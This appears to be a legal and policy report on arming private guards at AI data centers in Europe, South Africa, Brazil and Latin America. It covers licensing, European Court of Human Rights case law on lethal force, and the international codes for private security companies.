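Recent reform efforts in Germany and Austria have focused more on the quality of guards than on their weapons. Germany's interior ministry published a draft law for the private security industry in July 2023, during the previous parliament, according to the Lobbyregister (2026), the federal parliament's register of lobbying. In July 2026, an association of medium-sized security companies was still asking for a separate law with tighter and more consistent inspections, according to Lobbyregister's *Schaffung einheitlicher Rahmenbedingungen für das private Sicherheitsgewerbe durch ein eigenes Gesetz* (2025). The interior ministers of the German states have also put a legal duty to check the reliability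 of private security staff on the agenda of their conference, the Innenministerkonferenz.

Austria scored 40 points in Button and Stiernstedt's ranking, ahead of only the Czech Republic. According to a motion published by the Austrian parliament, the country has no uniform compulsory training for guards, and many recruits start work the day after a brief introduction. The motion calls for standard training in first aid, law and de-escalation, and in firearms where the job requires them.

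Lukas Brandweiner, a governing-party member of parliament, said in September 2026 that State Secretary Jörg Leichtfried had already prepared a draft law on security services. Brandweiner was responding to criticism from the trade union vida, and in APA-OTS's *Brandweiner* (2026) he stressed guards' responsibility at large events. A company planning a data center in Austria should expect the licensing rules to change during construction, but it has less reason to expect that using armed guards will become easier.

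### Working across a border

Companies based in one EU country can often sell services in another without a second licence, but the EU's 2006 Services Directive, which makes it easier to provide many services across borders, expressly excludes private security. Button and Stiernstedt therefore oversimplified when they wrote that a security company or guard operating lawfully in one member state can work in another under the home country's authorization.

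Despite the exclusion, the EU treaties still protect the freedom to provide services, so a government needs a good reason to restrict security companies from other member states. But a security company cannot use the directive to demand that the host state accept its home licence.

A guard who is licensed in one EU state should not carry a gun at work in another without that state's permission. A Spanish guard may have 180 hours of training and years of armed work in Madrid, but a German authority still has to decide whether a particular site in Germany is endangered and needs armed guards. Germany denies general carry permits even to most of its own security companies, so it would make little sense for a foreign permit to allow more. In France, the guard would need to meet the exceptional-risk test, which also depends on the particular site.

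Button and Stiernstedt argued for common minimum standards across the EU, partly because companies could otherwise use the laxest national rules to undercut the rest. In May 2026 the industry group CoESS called for private security to be left out of the planned EU Inc. regulation on a European company form, according to its *Newsroom*.

### The same data center in three countries

Suppose the foreign company from the earlier examples is choosing between sites near Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam. The building, chips and model weights would be the same at each site. The company wants armed guards at the gate and an armed patrol along the public road outside the fence.

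At a site near Frankfurt, the company's security contractor applies to the local weapons authority with a signed contract and a description of how attackers might raid the site. The police assess the threat. If they agree that the site is endangered and that guns would help, the contractor can arm its guards at the gate, and the patrol on the road can carry guns if it has carry permits. The company then has a reason to keep its contractor, because a cheaper one hired after two years would need permits for its own contract, and the site could be without armed guards in the meantime.

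The same file would need rewriting for a site near Paris. A threat to the transformers or the weights does not meet the French test unless people are also in exceptional danger. Evidence that an armed group plans to storm the site would help, because the guards' lives count, but evidence that a foreign intelligence service is looking for a way to copy the weights quietly would not. Even if the guards at the gate are allowed guns, the patrol on the road requires the prefect's permission and a proven risk of attack on the property. If the company owns the land, it might do better to move its fence outward and keep the patrol inside.

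Near Amsterdam, the company may not be able to apply for a permit to arm guards. Under the ban that the Small Arms Survey recorded for the Netherlands, the contractor could not give its guards guns, however valuable the weights or strong the evidence of a threat. The company could hire guards with the mandatory diploma to watch the cameras and check visitors. It would have to build barriers that hold attackers until the police arrive, and ask the police how long they would take to get there before it buys the land.

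## Lethal force to protect property under the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows force that may kill in order to protect people, but not to protect property alone. The Convention is a treaty that binds every EU member state and other countries such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. In nearly all of Europe, therefore, national law on when a guard licensed to carry a gun may fire it must comply with Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has broken the treaty.

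### Three purposes, none of them property

Article 2(2) allows potentially deadly force only if it is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes:

- defending any person from unlawful violence
- making a lawful arrest, or preventing the escape of someone lawfully detained
- lawfully putting down a riot or insurrection

The Council of Europe's *Right to life* describes the list as exhaustive, so a government cannot add a fourth purpose, such as saving a building or a trade secret. It also cannot suspend Article 2 in peacetime, even to protect a site it considers critical.

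Absolute necessity is a stricter test than the one the Court uses for limits on privacy or free speech. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), written by the Court's staff, the force must be strictly proportionate to one of the three purposes. Article 2 can apply even if the victim survives, as long as the force put his life at serious risk, so a site owner cannot avoid the test by telling guards to aim at the legs.

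### Shooting someone who runs away

The second purpose, arrest, looks the most promising for a site owner because a thief has committed a crime, guards can usually arrest him, and he may escape if nobody shoots.

The Court rejected that reasoning in a case about two Bulgarian conscripts, Kuncho Angelov and Kiril Petkov. They were serving short sentences for non-violent offences when they walked away from their place of work. Military police found them in a village in the middle of the day. Both men were unarmed, and the officers had a jeep to chase them in. A major shot them both dead with an automatic rifle. This was lawful under the army's regulations, which allowed officers to shoot any fugitive who ignored an oral warning and a warning shot.

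In *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Bulgaria had violated Article 2. The Court found that lethal force cannot in principle be absolutely necessary to arrest somebody who is known to pose no threat to life or limb and is not suspected of a violent offence, even if the fugitive escapes as a result. It also condemned Bulgaria's regulations because they did not require officers to consider what the fugitive had done or how dangerous he was.

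Entering a forbidden area does not by itself justify lethal force. In *Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005), Turkish soldiers shot dead an unarmed man who had entered the buffer zone that divides Cyprus, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the Convention. A data center guard can hardly claim a right to shoot an unarmed person for crossing a fence when soldiers may not do so at a military line.

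The law is less clear when someone flees by car. In *Ghaoui v. France* (2025), the Court accepted a police officer's shot at a car whose driver was leaving to evade questioning. The shot left the driver paraplegic. The judgment does not create a general right to fire at getaway cars, because the force must still serve one of the three purposes.

### Mistaken beliefs and bad planning

Guards and police sometimes shoot because they wrongly think someone is about to kill. The leading case on such mistakes began in Gibraltar in March 1988, when British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb, that any one of the three could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers fired when they saw hand movements that looked like attempts to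 detonate it. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot to save lives. Force can be justified if it rests on an honest belief that seems valid for good reasons at the time, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

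However, the Court held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2 through its control of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border. A soldier who was not an explosives expert had found the car suspicious because its aerial looked out of place, and the soldiers who shot the suspects heard this as a definite report of a bomb. They had also been trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

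The nine dissenting judges warned against hindsight. They argued that the authorities might not have had enough evidence to detain the suspects at the border, and that releasing them would have put the IRA on its guard. That is a reasonable criticism of the majority's view of the facts, but later judgments have kept the requirement to plan an operation so that lethal force is as unlikely as possible.

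Planning includes providing suitable equipment. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), security forces facing a violent demonstration used machine guns because they had no batons, riot shields, water cannon or tear gas. The European Court of Human Rights held that this force was not absolutely necessary. In *Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011), it held that a member of the security forces had used strictly proportionate force when he killed a demonstrator at a G8 summit. It also held that national rules must make the use of firearms depend on a careful assessment of the situation, with warning shots whenever possible. A data center that gives its guards only pistols could leave them, like the Turkish forces, without a less lethal option.

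The European Court of Human Rights considered mistaken beliefs again in *Armani da Silva v. the UK* (2016). In July 2005, police in London had shot Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian whom they mistook for a suicide bomber. His cousin complained that the authorities had refused to prosecute anyone. The Court held by 13 votes to four that the United Kingdom had met its duty to investigate.

The judges also considered English self-defence law, which requires only that a defendant honestly believed he had to use force. According to the legal magazine The Justice Gap, de Menezes's family had argued that Article 2 also required a good reason for the belief. An intervener wanted courts to judge the belief by an objective standard of reasonableness. The Court held that the English definition does not fall short of Article 2, in a passage quoted by the legal blog ObiterJ (2016).

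As a compromise, the Court asked whether the belief was subjectively reasonable, meaning the person had reasons that seemed good to him in the circumstances. If he had none, the Court would doubt that he honestly held the belief. Critics can still object that this test gives too much protection to a frightened and badly trained guard. The lesson for site owners is to train guards well enough that their honest beliefs are usually right.

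### How a treaty between states reaches a private guard

The Convention binds states, so nobody can sue a private guard in the European Court of Human Rights. A guard who kills somebody is answerable in the host state's criminal courts. But Article 2 requires the state to protect life by law, and this duty covers private activities as well as public ones.

The state must first have suitable laws, including criminal laws against unlawful killing. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), which followed a school shooting by a student with a licensed gun, the European Court of Human Rights treated the use of firearms as a dangerous activity that states must regulate. A government that issued gun permits to security companies without checking the guards would find it hard to defend that practice after a wrongful shooting.

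The authorities must also open an investigation without waiting for the family to complain, and it must be independent and capable of establishing whether the force was justified.

In August 2015, a couple in Ukraine had a dispute with the staff of a café, which called in guards from a private security company. The couple said the guards beat them and sprayed tear gas in their eyes. The government said the couple were drunk and had torn the guards' uniforms. Police questioned only two of the eight guards, and by the time they tried to identify the rest, the company's records no longer existed. The authorities closed the case five times.

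In *Case of Ivanyuta v. Ukraine* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Ukraine had breached its duty to investigate and awarded the couple €4,500. It applied Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, because the injuries were minor. But it rejected the claim that Ukraine was responsible for the violence itself, because the company was not attached to the police or any other state body, and a state licence alone did not make its guards' actions those of the state.

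The case has limited value as a precedent because only three judges decided it and nobody died. But its reasoning suggests that a host state is not automatically responsible when a data center's licensed guard fires a shot, though it would be responsible for failing to investigate. The site should therefore preserve camera footage and duty records after any use of force.

The state is responsible for the actions of guards who exercise public powers. This includes police officers whose salaries are paid by the site, and it can include officers who are off duty. In *Kovalenko v. Ukraine* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the violence of off-duty officers to the state because strong evidence showed that they had acted as representatives of law enforcement. If an owner hires off-duty police as guards, the state could therefore be responsible for their use of force, which would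 then have to meet the full test of absolute necessity. The state is also liable if its agents connive at a killing by private persons.

Guards and police who work together also need a clear division of responsibility. In 2010, protesters in Kharkiv, Ukraine, tried to stop workers from felling trees for a new road. A private company and a firm owned by the local authority supplied guards, and the police planned to send 27 officers a day. Clashes broke out, and some people wore the municipal firm's badges without working for it. According to the Court's summary of *Chernega and Others v. Ukraine* (2019), the state failed to keep the protests peaceful because it lacked clear rules dividing responsibility between police and guards. A data center that expects protests should agree on that division with the police in writing beforehand.

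Article 2 can also require the police to protect people at a site. The duty arises if the authorities know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people from someone else's crime. They must then take reasonable measures within their powers, though they do not have to succeed. If the owner learns that a gang plans to attack the night shift, it should tell the police at once, because they cannot then say they did not know. The duty protects the technicians, and the chips and model weights only incidentally.

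### National laws that seem to allow more

Moldova is a party to the Convention, and its law let guards use firearms to defend property against an armed assault. Whether such a law breaches Article 2 is debatable.

A government could defend a law allowing lethal force to protect property by arguing that Article 2(2) applies mainly to state agents. When private people use force, the state must protect life by law, which leaves it more choice. In a case about a Bulgarian officer who died in a police operation, the European Court of Human Rights described the standard for such protective duties as less stringent than absolute necessity. The government could also cite *McCann*, where the Court held that the difference in wording between the national test for lethal force and the Convention's test did not by itself violate Article 2.

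The opposing argument, based on the treaty's text, is that if a state may not authorize its own police to kill for property, it should not be able to authorize a security company to do so. A government also cannot rely on its courts to correct an overly permissive statute. Bulgaria's supreme court had said that force must be proportionate, but investigators in the *Nachova* case applied the regulations as written and cleared the major.

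The second argument is stronger for guards who carry guns under a state permit than for an ordinary person who reacts to a burglar, because the state has decided to arm the guards and can attach conditions. England gives householders extra latitude, which raises a similar dispute.

A company should write its rules to the stricter standard everywhere in Europe. A guard who follows a permissive national law may escape conviction, but the company would then be relying on a law that the European Court of Human Rights might find in breach of the Convention.

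### Four scenes at a data center

Suppose a European state has allowed a data center to arm its guards, and one of them is on duty at the loading bay at night.

In a hypothetical case, a technician walks out with a storage device that holds the model weights. The guard recognizes him, can see both his hands and knows that he is unarmed. She may block his way, lock the vehicle gate, call the police, and hold him if national law lets her arrest him. She may not shoot, even if he is about to reach a waiting car, because he is a non-violent suspect who threatens nobody, like the two Bulgarian conscripts.

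If the guard cannot see the thief's hands and honestly mistakes the device for a pistol, a court might excuse the shot, but it would then ask why she believed he was armed. A manager who had told her to assume that every thief is armed would have repeated the mistake made in Gibraltar, where an assumption was treated as fact.

Now the technician pulls a knife and lunges at her. The first purpose in Article 2(2) covers "any person", which includes the guard, so she may shoot if nothing less will stop him. In *Mendy v. France* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a police officer had used proportionate force when he killed a man who was threatening another man's life with a knife. But if the guard could safely shut a door between them, she would struggle to show that shooting was absolutely necessary. Once the technician drops the knife and runs, she has to stop shooting,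 even though he still has the weights.

In the third scene, raiders with rifles break into a hall where six technicians are working. The guard may shoot to protect the technicians and herself. She does not have to wait for the raiders to fire if their behavior gives her good reason to think they are about to.

A police or military response force has the same right, but its commanders must also plan for the technicians' safety. After terrorists seized a school in Beslan in 2004, Russian forces killed some of the hostages during the rescue. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the Court found a violation and held that national rules must exclude weapons that carry unwarranted consequences. Explosives or heavy automatic fire would be hard to justify in a hall where staff are hiding between the racks. The operator can help by giving the police floor plans and a way to find out who is inside.

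In the fourth scene, the guard may shoot a saboteur who is about to detonate a bomb beside an occupied control room, to protect the people inside. In *McCann*, the Court accepted that preventing an explosion was a lawful reason to shoot. If the saboteur is cutting the cables of an unoccupied cooling plant, the guard may not shoot him, no matter how much the damage would cost.

A harder case is a saboteur who cuts the power to servers that a hospital uses to monitor patients. The guard would need good reason to believe that patients would die within minutes, that no backup would take over, and that only a shot could stop him. It is also unclear whether cutting a cable counts as "unlawful violence" against patients in another building. I doubt a guard would know enough to meet these conditions, and an operator of life-critical services would do better to keep a second site ready to take over.

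### Weights that could cost lives later

The best argument for shooting the unarmed technician is that the guard would be defending future victims rather than property. A hostile state or a terrorist group could eventually use the stolen model weights to plan deadly attacks, and nobody can take back a copy once it has spread. The loading bay may be the last place where anyone can prevent that spread.

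The argument has some force because the European Court of Human Rights does not always require danger to be minutes away. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), it accepted that people who had lived for years among illegally dumped and burned waste faced an imminent risk to life. But that case was about the state's duty to protect residents, not whether anyone could shoot the people dumping the waste. The phrase "real and immediate risk" also comes from cases about that duty. Lethal force has to meet the stricter test of absolute necessity, so a danger too remote to trigger the duty is a very weak reason to shoot.

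Several other things have to happen before the theft can cause a death. The technician has to deliver the weights to somebody who can run the model. That person has to decide to use it for an attack, the model has to make a real difference, and the attack has to succeed. Police could arrest the technician on the road or the buyer a week later. The guard at the loading bay usually cannot know whether the technician is working for terrorists, a competitor or himself.

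The case would be harder to decide if the security services had solid evidence that the buyer needed the weights for a particular attack the next morning. Even then, a shot would be lawful only if there were no other way to stop the technician or the attack. Authorities with that much warning should have planned to arrest him before he reached the loading bay.

Managers might also be tempted to tell guards that thousands of people will die if the weights leave the building. A guard who believed this and fired might convince a court that her belief was honest. The court would then have to ask who had presented this guess to her as fact.

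## South Africa and Latin America: private guards who are routinely armed

A data center owner in Johannesburg or São Paulo can hire armed private guards without proving the site faces exceptional danger. South Africa and Brazil license the security company, which can then arm guards for ordinary customers. But South Africa has struggled to keep track of the guns its security companies hold.

### From company to guard in South Africa

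Every security company and guard in South Africa must register with the Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority (PSIRA) (Daily Maverick, 2025). Guns require a separate licence. Section 20 of the *Firearms Control Act, 2000* lets the Registrar of Firearms, who is also the national police commissioner, license a security company to possess any firearm that the Act does not prohibit.

The security company holds the gun and issues it to the guard. A regulation in the Government Gazette (2005) allows the company to issue guns only to security officers it employs, who must have a competency certificate or have completed prescribed training and a test in handling firearms. A data center owner therefore cannot borrow its contractor's pistols for its own staff.

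South Africa had 637,675 active guards and 17,146 active security companies in September 2026, according to *Private security 'opens door to crime'* (Mabena, 2026). In 2023/24 it had 608,977 guards and 150,388 police, or about four guards per officer, according to TimesLIVE's *Gun Free SA calls for stricter oversight in private security sector* (2025). eNCA's *Unprotected protectors* (2026) put the ratio at roughly three to one, possibly because it also counted civilian police staff or municipal forces.

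Most of these guards do not have a gun. Security companies held 126,529 licensed firearms in 2024, about one for every five guards, although guards on different shifts can share a weapon. Companies in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, held 77,089 of them, according to the trade news site ProtectionWeb.

### When a South African guard may shoot

Under South Africa's Criminal Procedure Act 1977, a private guard may arrest anyone who commits theft or housebreaking in front of him. If the suspect resists or flees, section 49 allows guards and police alike to use force that is reasonably necessary and proportional. They may use deadly force only if the suspect poses a threat of serious violence, or if he is reasonably suspected of a crime that involved inflicting or threatening serious bodily harm and there is no other reasonable way to arrest him, then or later.

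An older version of section 49 was much more permissive. A father and son relied on it after they shot at burglars at their bakery and killed one. In *S v Walters* (2002), the Constitutional Court struck down the provision because it allowed people to kill suspects who had threatened nobody. Under the current wording, a guard may not shoot an unarmed technician who flees with a copy of the model weights.

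The guard might instead claim private defence, the South African term for self-defence, which the courts have at times extended to property. In *S v Van Wyk* (1967), a shopkeeper who had been burgled repeatedly rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who broke in, and it killed a burglar. The country's highest court at the time accepted that killing to protect property could be lawful. But that judgment predates the 1996 constitution, which protects the right to life. After *Walters*, a company would be taking a serious legal risk if it told guards they could shoot to save equipment.

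### Lost guns and criminal owners

South African security companies reported 1,646 guns lost or stolen over about a year, and another 847 in the first half of 2024/25, according to BusinessTech's *SA Police beat private security in one key area*. The annual figure is about 1.3 percent of the companies' guns.

The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, reports in *Criminal links of South Africa's private security companies also require scrutiny* that private security companies lost 138 guns a month and the police about 55. The comparison leaves out how many guns the police have, so it does not show that companies are more careless.

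Police seem to recover few of the lost guns. In the National Assembly's *Question 1742* (2026), the acting police minister reported that police had recovered 205 guns belonging to security companies and 154 of their own since April 2025. The reply gives the end date as December 2026, which was still in the future, while The Common Sense's *SAPS Can't Track the Guns It Has Lost* gives December 2025. At 138 a month, companies would have lost about 1,240 guns in the nine months from April to December 2025.

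Private owners were once a far larger source of lost guns. The Small Arms Survey (2008) found that civilians reported an average of 18,731 guns lost or stolen each year between 2000 and 2006.

The official murder figures do not count killings by guards separately. According to the National Assembly's *Question 2492* (2026), licensed owners murdered 75 people with legal guns in 2025/26, while people with unlicensed guns murdered 9,323. A murder with a pistol stolen from a security company would presumably fall into the second group. Police have investigated guards for murder and for robbing cash vans, according to Mabena's *Murder, robberies and illegal firearms tarnish private security reputation* (2026).

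Criminals can also get guns by owning a security company. The Institute for Security Studies describes the case of Vusimuzi "Cat" Matlala, whose company registered with PSIRA in 2017 despite his 2001 conviction. In December 2024, police seized numerous firearms, including two R5 assault rifles, from his home and the company's premises. He is now on trial for procurement fraud and attempted murder. In October 2025, PSIRA announced a review of the company's registration, more than two years after reports that the company had irregular dealings with a municipal police force.

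Suspending a company does not automatically remove its guns. In August 2026, police seized 100 firearms from a Soweto security company that had not disposed of them after PSIRA suspended its accreditation, according to *100 illegal firearms seized from Soweto security company in police raid* (Coetzer, 2026).

By August 2024, PSIRA had prosecuted more than 8,700 cases, withdrawn over 4,400 company registrations and imposed R100 million in fines, according to ProtectionWeb. It aims to inspect companies every year, as far as its budget allows. In May 2026, a committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2026) criticized the regulator for lacking a properly constituted governing council and failing to discipline implicated officials. The president has authorized an investigation into its training contracts, under which only 118 of 6,500 learners reportedly received accreditation, according to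 a speech published by a small opposition party as *PSIRA must ensure stronger compliance in the private security sector* (2026).

### The draft firearms rules of 2025

Police Minister Senzo Mchunu published draft rules on security companies' guns in March 2025. An earlier draft from 2019 had covered the same subject. The shooting association NATSHOOT, which opposes the new draft, summarized it in *Proposed Amendments to the PSIRA Regulations Act 56 of 2001*:

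- PSIRA could stop a company from issuing guns while it was under investigation.
- Guards could carry guns in malls, hospitals, schools and similar public places only if a risk assessment supported it and no other protection was available.
- Semi-automatic rifles would be limited to cash transport, critical infrastructure and anti-poaching work, unless PSIRA approved another use.
- Companies would have to put a tracking device in every gun and pay for yearly medical assessments of armed guards.
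- Companies could no longer use tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets.

A data center closed to the public is probably not a "similar public place", so its guards could still carry pistols. Their right to carry rifles would depend on whether the site counted as critical infrastructure. The power to act during an investigation could cause the owner more trouble, since a complaint about a guard at a shopping mall might lead to the same contractor's guards being disarmed at the data center.

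More than 12,000 people objected through one campaign group's website within 24 hours, according to Moonstone's *Proposed regulations 'will severely hamper' security firms' ability to operate*. Fidelity Services Group, a large security company, argued that armed guards deter criminals and respond quickly at places that criminals often target. It also objected to the cost of the tracking devices.

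PSIRA replied that the draft was not a ban on guns (The Citizen, *Clarity given on private security industry's proposed 'firearms ban'*). It defended tracking as a way to prevent theft and to show who had a gun at the time of a shooting (Mossel Bay Advertiser, *PSIRA rejects claims that proposed regulations will impede security firms' operations*, 2025). Tracking seems a reasonable response to the loss of more than 100 guns a month, although a tracker no longer helps once a thief removes it.

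The regulator's case against tasers and tear gas is weaker. It said these weapons can cause serious injuries, but bullets cause worse ones. Fidelity said its guards use tasers and tear gas to calm violent situations without killing anyone. Without them, an armed guard would have few options between bare hands and a pistol.

Gun Free South Africa, which campaigns for tighter gun control, supported the draft. In *Parliament's smoking gun* (Daily Maverick, 2026), the group's director Stanley Maphosa and Minenhle Mdiniso argued that legal and illegal guns form a single pool, because theft, loss and corruption move guns from one to the other. They noted that the share of murders committed with firearms rose from 29 percent in 2015/16 to 44 percent in 2023/24. That increase does not show how much security companies contributed.

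Fidelity's claim about deterrence is hard to test. Owners tend to put armed guards where robberies are already common, so an armed site may have more robberies than an unarmed one even if the guards prevent many. A fair test would compare similar sites before and after some of them armed their guards. Fidelity also sells armed protection, so its experience alone is weak evidence that a data center would lose less with armed guards.

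*Building Hope For Law Abiding Citizens* (Deal, 2025) reports that the deputy police minister was still defending the draft in May 2025. By July, Mchunu faced accusations connected to guns and the security industry, which he denied. allAfrica's *Mchunu's Private Security Firearms Plans May Misfire If Mkhwanazi Scandal Grows* suggested that the scandal could derail his plans. An acting minister has since taken over. A site owner should treat the draft as a proposal and ask PSIRA whether any part of it has become law.

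In October 2026 the debate was about a wider bill to amend the Firearms Control Act. Ian Cameron, who chairs parliament's police committee, opposed it in *When the state fails to protect you* (2026), arguing that it would disarm law-abiding citizens whom the state does not protect. According to The Common Sense, the proposed change would remove self-defence as a reason for owning a gun. Security companies hold guns under business licences, so this would not necessarily disarm them.

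### Brazil: one federal police force in charge

Brazil's Federal Police control private security. Under *Lei 14.967* (2024), the country's new private security statute, a company needs their authorization before it can offer any security service. Customers must check that a contractor's papers are in order before choosing it.

A site owner can hire a specialized company or set up its own guard service, armed or unarmed, according to the Federal Police course book *Caderno didático formação e atualização do operador de sistema eletrônico*. An in-house service may protect only its owner. The law prohibits freelance guards and guard cooperatives, so a data center cannot simply pay a retired police officer to stand guard with a pistol.

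The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 14.967* (2024) sets a penalty of one to three years' detention and a fine for running an armed security service as a partner or owner without authorization. An authorized company that breaks other rules may be able to sign a settlement with the Federal Police. The settlement suspends the proceedings against the company while it complies.

The statute also requires a company moving cash for a bank to use an armored vehicle with at least four specially qualified guards, including the driver, according to the text published by Congresso em Foco.

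Fenavist (2025), the industry's federation, called the law a historic milestone but said it was too early to evaluate it.

Brazil's Penal Code allows people to defend any right, including property, against an unjust attack that is under way or imminent, but they must use only the necessary means, and in moderation. Shooting an unarmed thief to recover a storage device would very probably fail that test.

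### Other Latin American rules

The Small Arms Survey's 2011 study found that Latin American security companies had about ten times as many guns per employee as those in Western Europe. Guatemala had about six guards per police officer in 2008. South African security companies now have one gun for every five guards, which is below the study's range for Latin America.

Other countries in the region have different rules from Brazil's. Colombia caps the number of guns each security company can have, so the owner of a large site would have to ask whether its contractor had enough available. Mexico requires the owners of security companies to be Mexican, so a foreign AI company could not set up its own subsidiary to sell guard services there.

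### Hiring armed guards in Johannesburg and São Paulo

In Johannesburg, the owner can hire a registered company with a firearms licence to put armed guards at the gate and inside the fence. The owner can also buy armed response, where the company sends armed officers by car when an alarm goes off. So a private company can supply much of the response force, which in England would have to come from the police.

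Before signing, the owner should check who owns the contractor, how many guns it has lost and whether PSIRA is investigating it. A second company on standby would help if the regulator suspended the first.

In São Paulo, the owner can hire an authorized contractor or run its own armed service. Running its own service gives the owner direct control over hiring and training, but it has to answer to the Federal Police for the guns. If it uses a contractor, it still has to check that the contractor is authorized.

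Private security does not replace the police in South Africa or Brazil. At a meeting with security companies before demonstrations planned for June 2026, the South African Government described private security as a force multiplier for the police. Brazil's statute bars private security from obstructing the police or the armed forces, so an owner cannot use its guards to keep either force out of an operation at the site.

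Guards may hold a thief they catch at the fence but must hand him over to the police. If he escapes with the storage device, the police have to find him and search the house where he has hidden it.

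## International codes for private security companies

The international standards for private security companies do not override national laws that forbid guards to carry guns. The Montreux Document of 2008 restates governments' existing duties regarding private military and security companies (PMSCs). The International Code of Conduct, from 2010, contains rules that security companies promise to follow. Neither is a treaty, but a data center owner can make the Code binding on its contractor by writing it into the contract.

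### The Montreux Document

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross launched the talks that led to the Montreux Document in early 2006, and 17 states adopted it in September 2008. Sixty-one states and three international organizations now support it, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) page *The Montreux Document*. *Defining State Responsibility for PMSCs* (2024) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China among the supporters. Joining is much easier than ratifying a treaty, because a state only has to send Switzerland a diplomatic note, for which DCAF offers a template.

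The first part of the document covers duties under human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). It sets out separate duties for the contracting state, which hires the company, the territorial state, where the company works, and the home state, where the company is based. It also explains when a contracting state is liable for the conduct of private individuals, and describes the legal duties of companies, their employees and their superiors.

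The second part lists good practices, such as licensing, transparent rules and closer supervision. The document creates no new obligations, so a state does not break international law merely by ignoring a good practice. The duties in the first part bind states only because they come from existing law.

Suppose an American AI company hires a British security company to guard a data center in Norway. Under the Montreux Document, Norway is the territorial state and the United Kingdom is the home state, but there is no contracting state because the client is a company. The document also deals with operations during armed conflict, and Norway is at peace. The document could matter more for a site in the Gulf, where missiles and drones struck data centers in 2026.

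Switzerland has written home-state duties into law. The arrival of the security company Aegis added to the pressure for the law, according to the FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*. Companies must now notify the government before offering security services abroad from Switzerland. In 2025 they filed 82 declarations, and the authorities prohibited none of the activities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Private security services provided abroad in 2025* (2026). Swiss prosecutors received two criminal complaints.

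### What the Code requires of an armed guard

The *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021) is the current version of the Code, which the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees. The Code covers security work wherever there is a risk of human rights abuses, including outside war zones.

Guards must take all reasonable steps to avoid using force and may never use more than is strictly necessary. They may fire at a person only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop "a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life".

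The Code's list of purposes is narrower than the one in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also includes arrests, escapes and riots. Under the Code, a guard may not shoot a violent robber just to stop him getting away. Neither list includes the protection of property.

The Code requires all force to comply with the applicable law, so a guard who shot an unarmed thief in Europe would have to defend that decision under national law. An AI company might argue that stealing model weights is a "particularly serious crime", especially since the Code does not expressly require the threat to life in such a crime to be imminent, but the Code would not excuse the shooting under national law.

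Before a company arms a guard, it must check for relevant criminal convictions, dishonourable discharges, and earlier jobs that ended because of documented violations of the Code's principles. It must also check for other conduct that casts doubt on the person's fitness to carry a weapon. Applicants must give access to their employment records, including those from the army or police.

The Code requires guards to train on the type and model of weapon they will carry, and to repeat the training regularly. It sets no minimum number of hours, whereas Germany requires a 24-hour course. Companies should also store weapons securely, record who received each one and when, and account for all ammunition. These records could help South African companies trace some of the guns they lose, but they wouldn't prevent robberies.

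### Certification and monitoring

Certification mainly concerns a company's systems and policies. ICoCA's *The Articles of Association* requires a company first to be certified under a standard that the board recognizes, then to supply any further information the board wants about the company's effect on human rights. Certification lasts three years. According to the UN Human Rights Council study of national laws, ISO 18788, an international management standard for security companies, grew out of a standard that the US Department of Defense supported and required of companies competing for its contracts.

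Companies can also join as transitional members, which must obtain certification by a deadline, or as affiliates, which have no deadline. In November 2025, the Association had 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates, according to ICoCA (2025). By April 2026, the total had risen from 177 to 189 companies, operating in 97 countries, according to ICoCA (2026). This is a tiny part of the industry, since South Africa alone has more than 17,000 active security companies.

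Ten governments are members: Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Uruguay and, most recently, Belize and Panama. No Gulf state is a member, and neither are Japan, India, France or Germany.

The Association monitors companies by collecting public information, requiring them to assess their own performance and sometimes visiting sites. It had no more than ten full-time employees in 2024, so it cannot watch many guards directly. Security companies' fees supplied about 39 percent of its income that year, and governments supplied more than half.

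In December 2024, the Association visited the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania after UN human rights experts alleged abuses there. Staff spoke to guards, managers, police, civil society groups and local people. They found no credible evidence that the certified security company had committed abuses, but they did not investigate the police. At a data center with private guards inside the fence and police outside, a similar review could leave out the police, who would have most of the guns. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a separate set of guidelines, cover companies' relations with police and soldiers.

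### From a shooting to a sanction

In the earlier example, a technician walks out of a data center with the model weights. If a guard from a certified company shot him in the leg as he ran away, the guard would be breaking the Code, because the technician was unarmed and threatened nobody.

The security company must hold an internal inquiry and write an incident report that records who was involved, what led to the shooting, any injuries and how the company responded. The data center owner gets a copy, and so do the authorities if the law requires it. The Code's rule on incident reports does not require the company to send a copy to the Association, so the Association might never hear of the shooting unless somebody else reports it.

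The technician can complain to the Association himself. ICoCA's *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020) requires him to name the company, describe what happened, give the place and date, provide contact details and confirm that the complaint is true. The secretariat returns an incomplete complaint, but he may correct and resubmit it.

A shooting is likely to involve an alleged crime, which can halt the complaint process. The secretariat has to identify the responsible police or judicial authority, and it stops work on the complaint until the board decides whether to refer the case and whether to continue with any part of it. The pause makes sense because a private inquiry could interfere with a criminal one. But if the police do nothing, the technician may get neither a private inquiry nor a criminal investigation.

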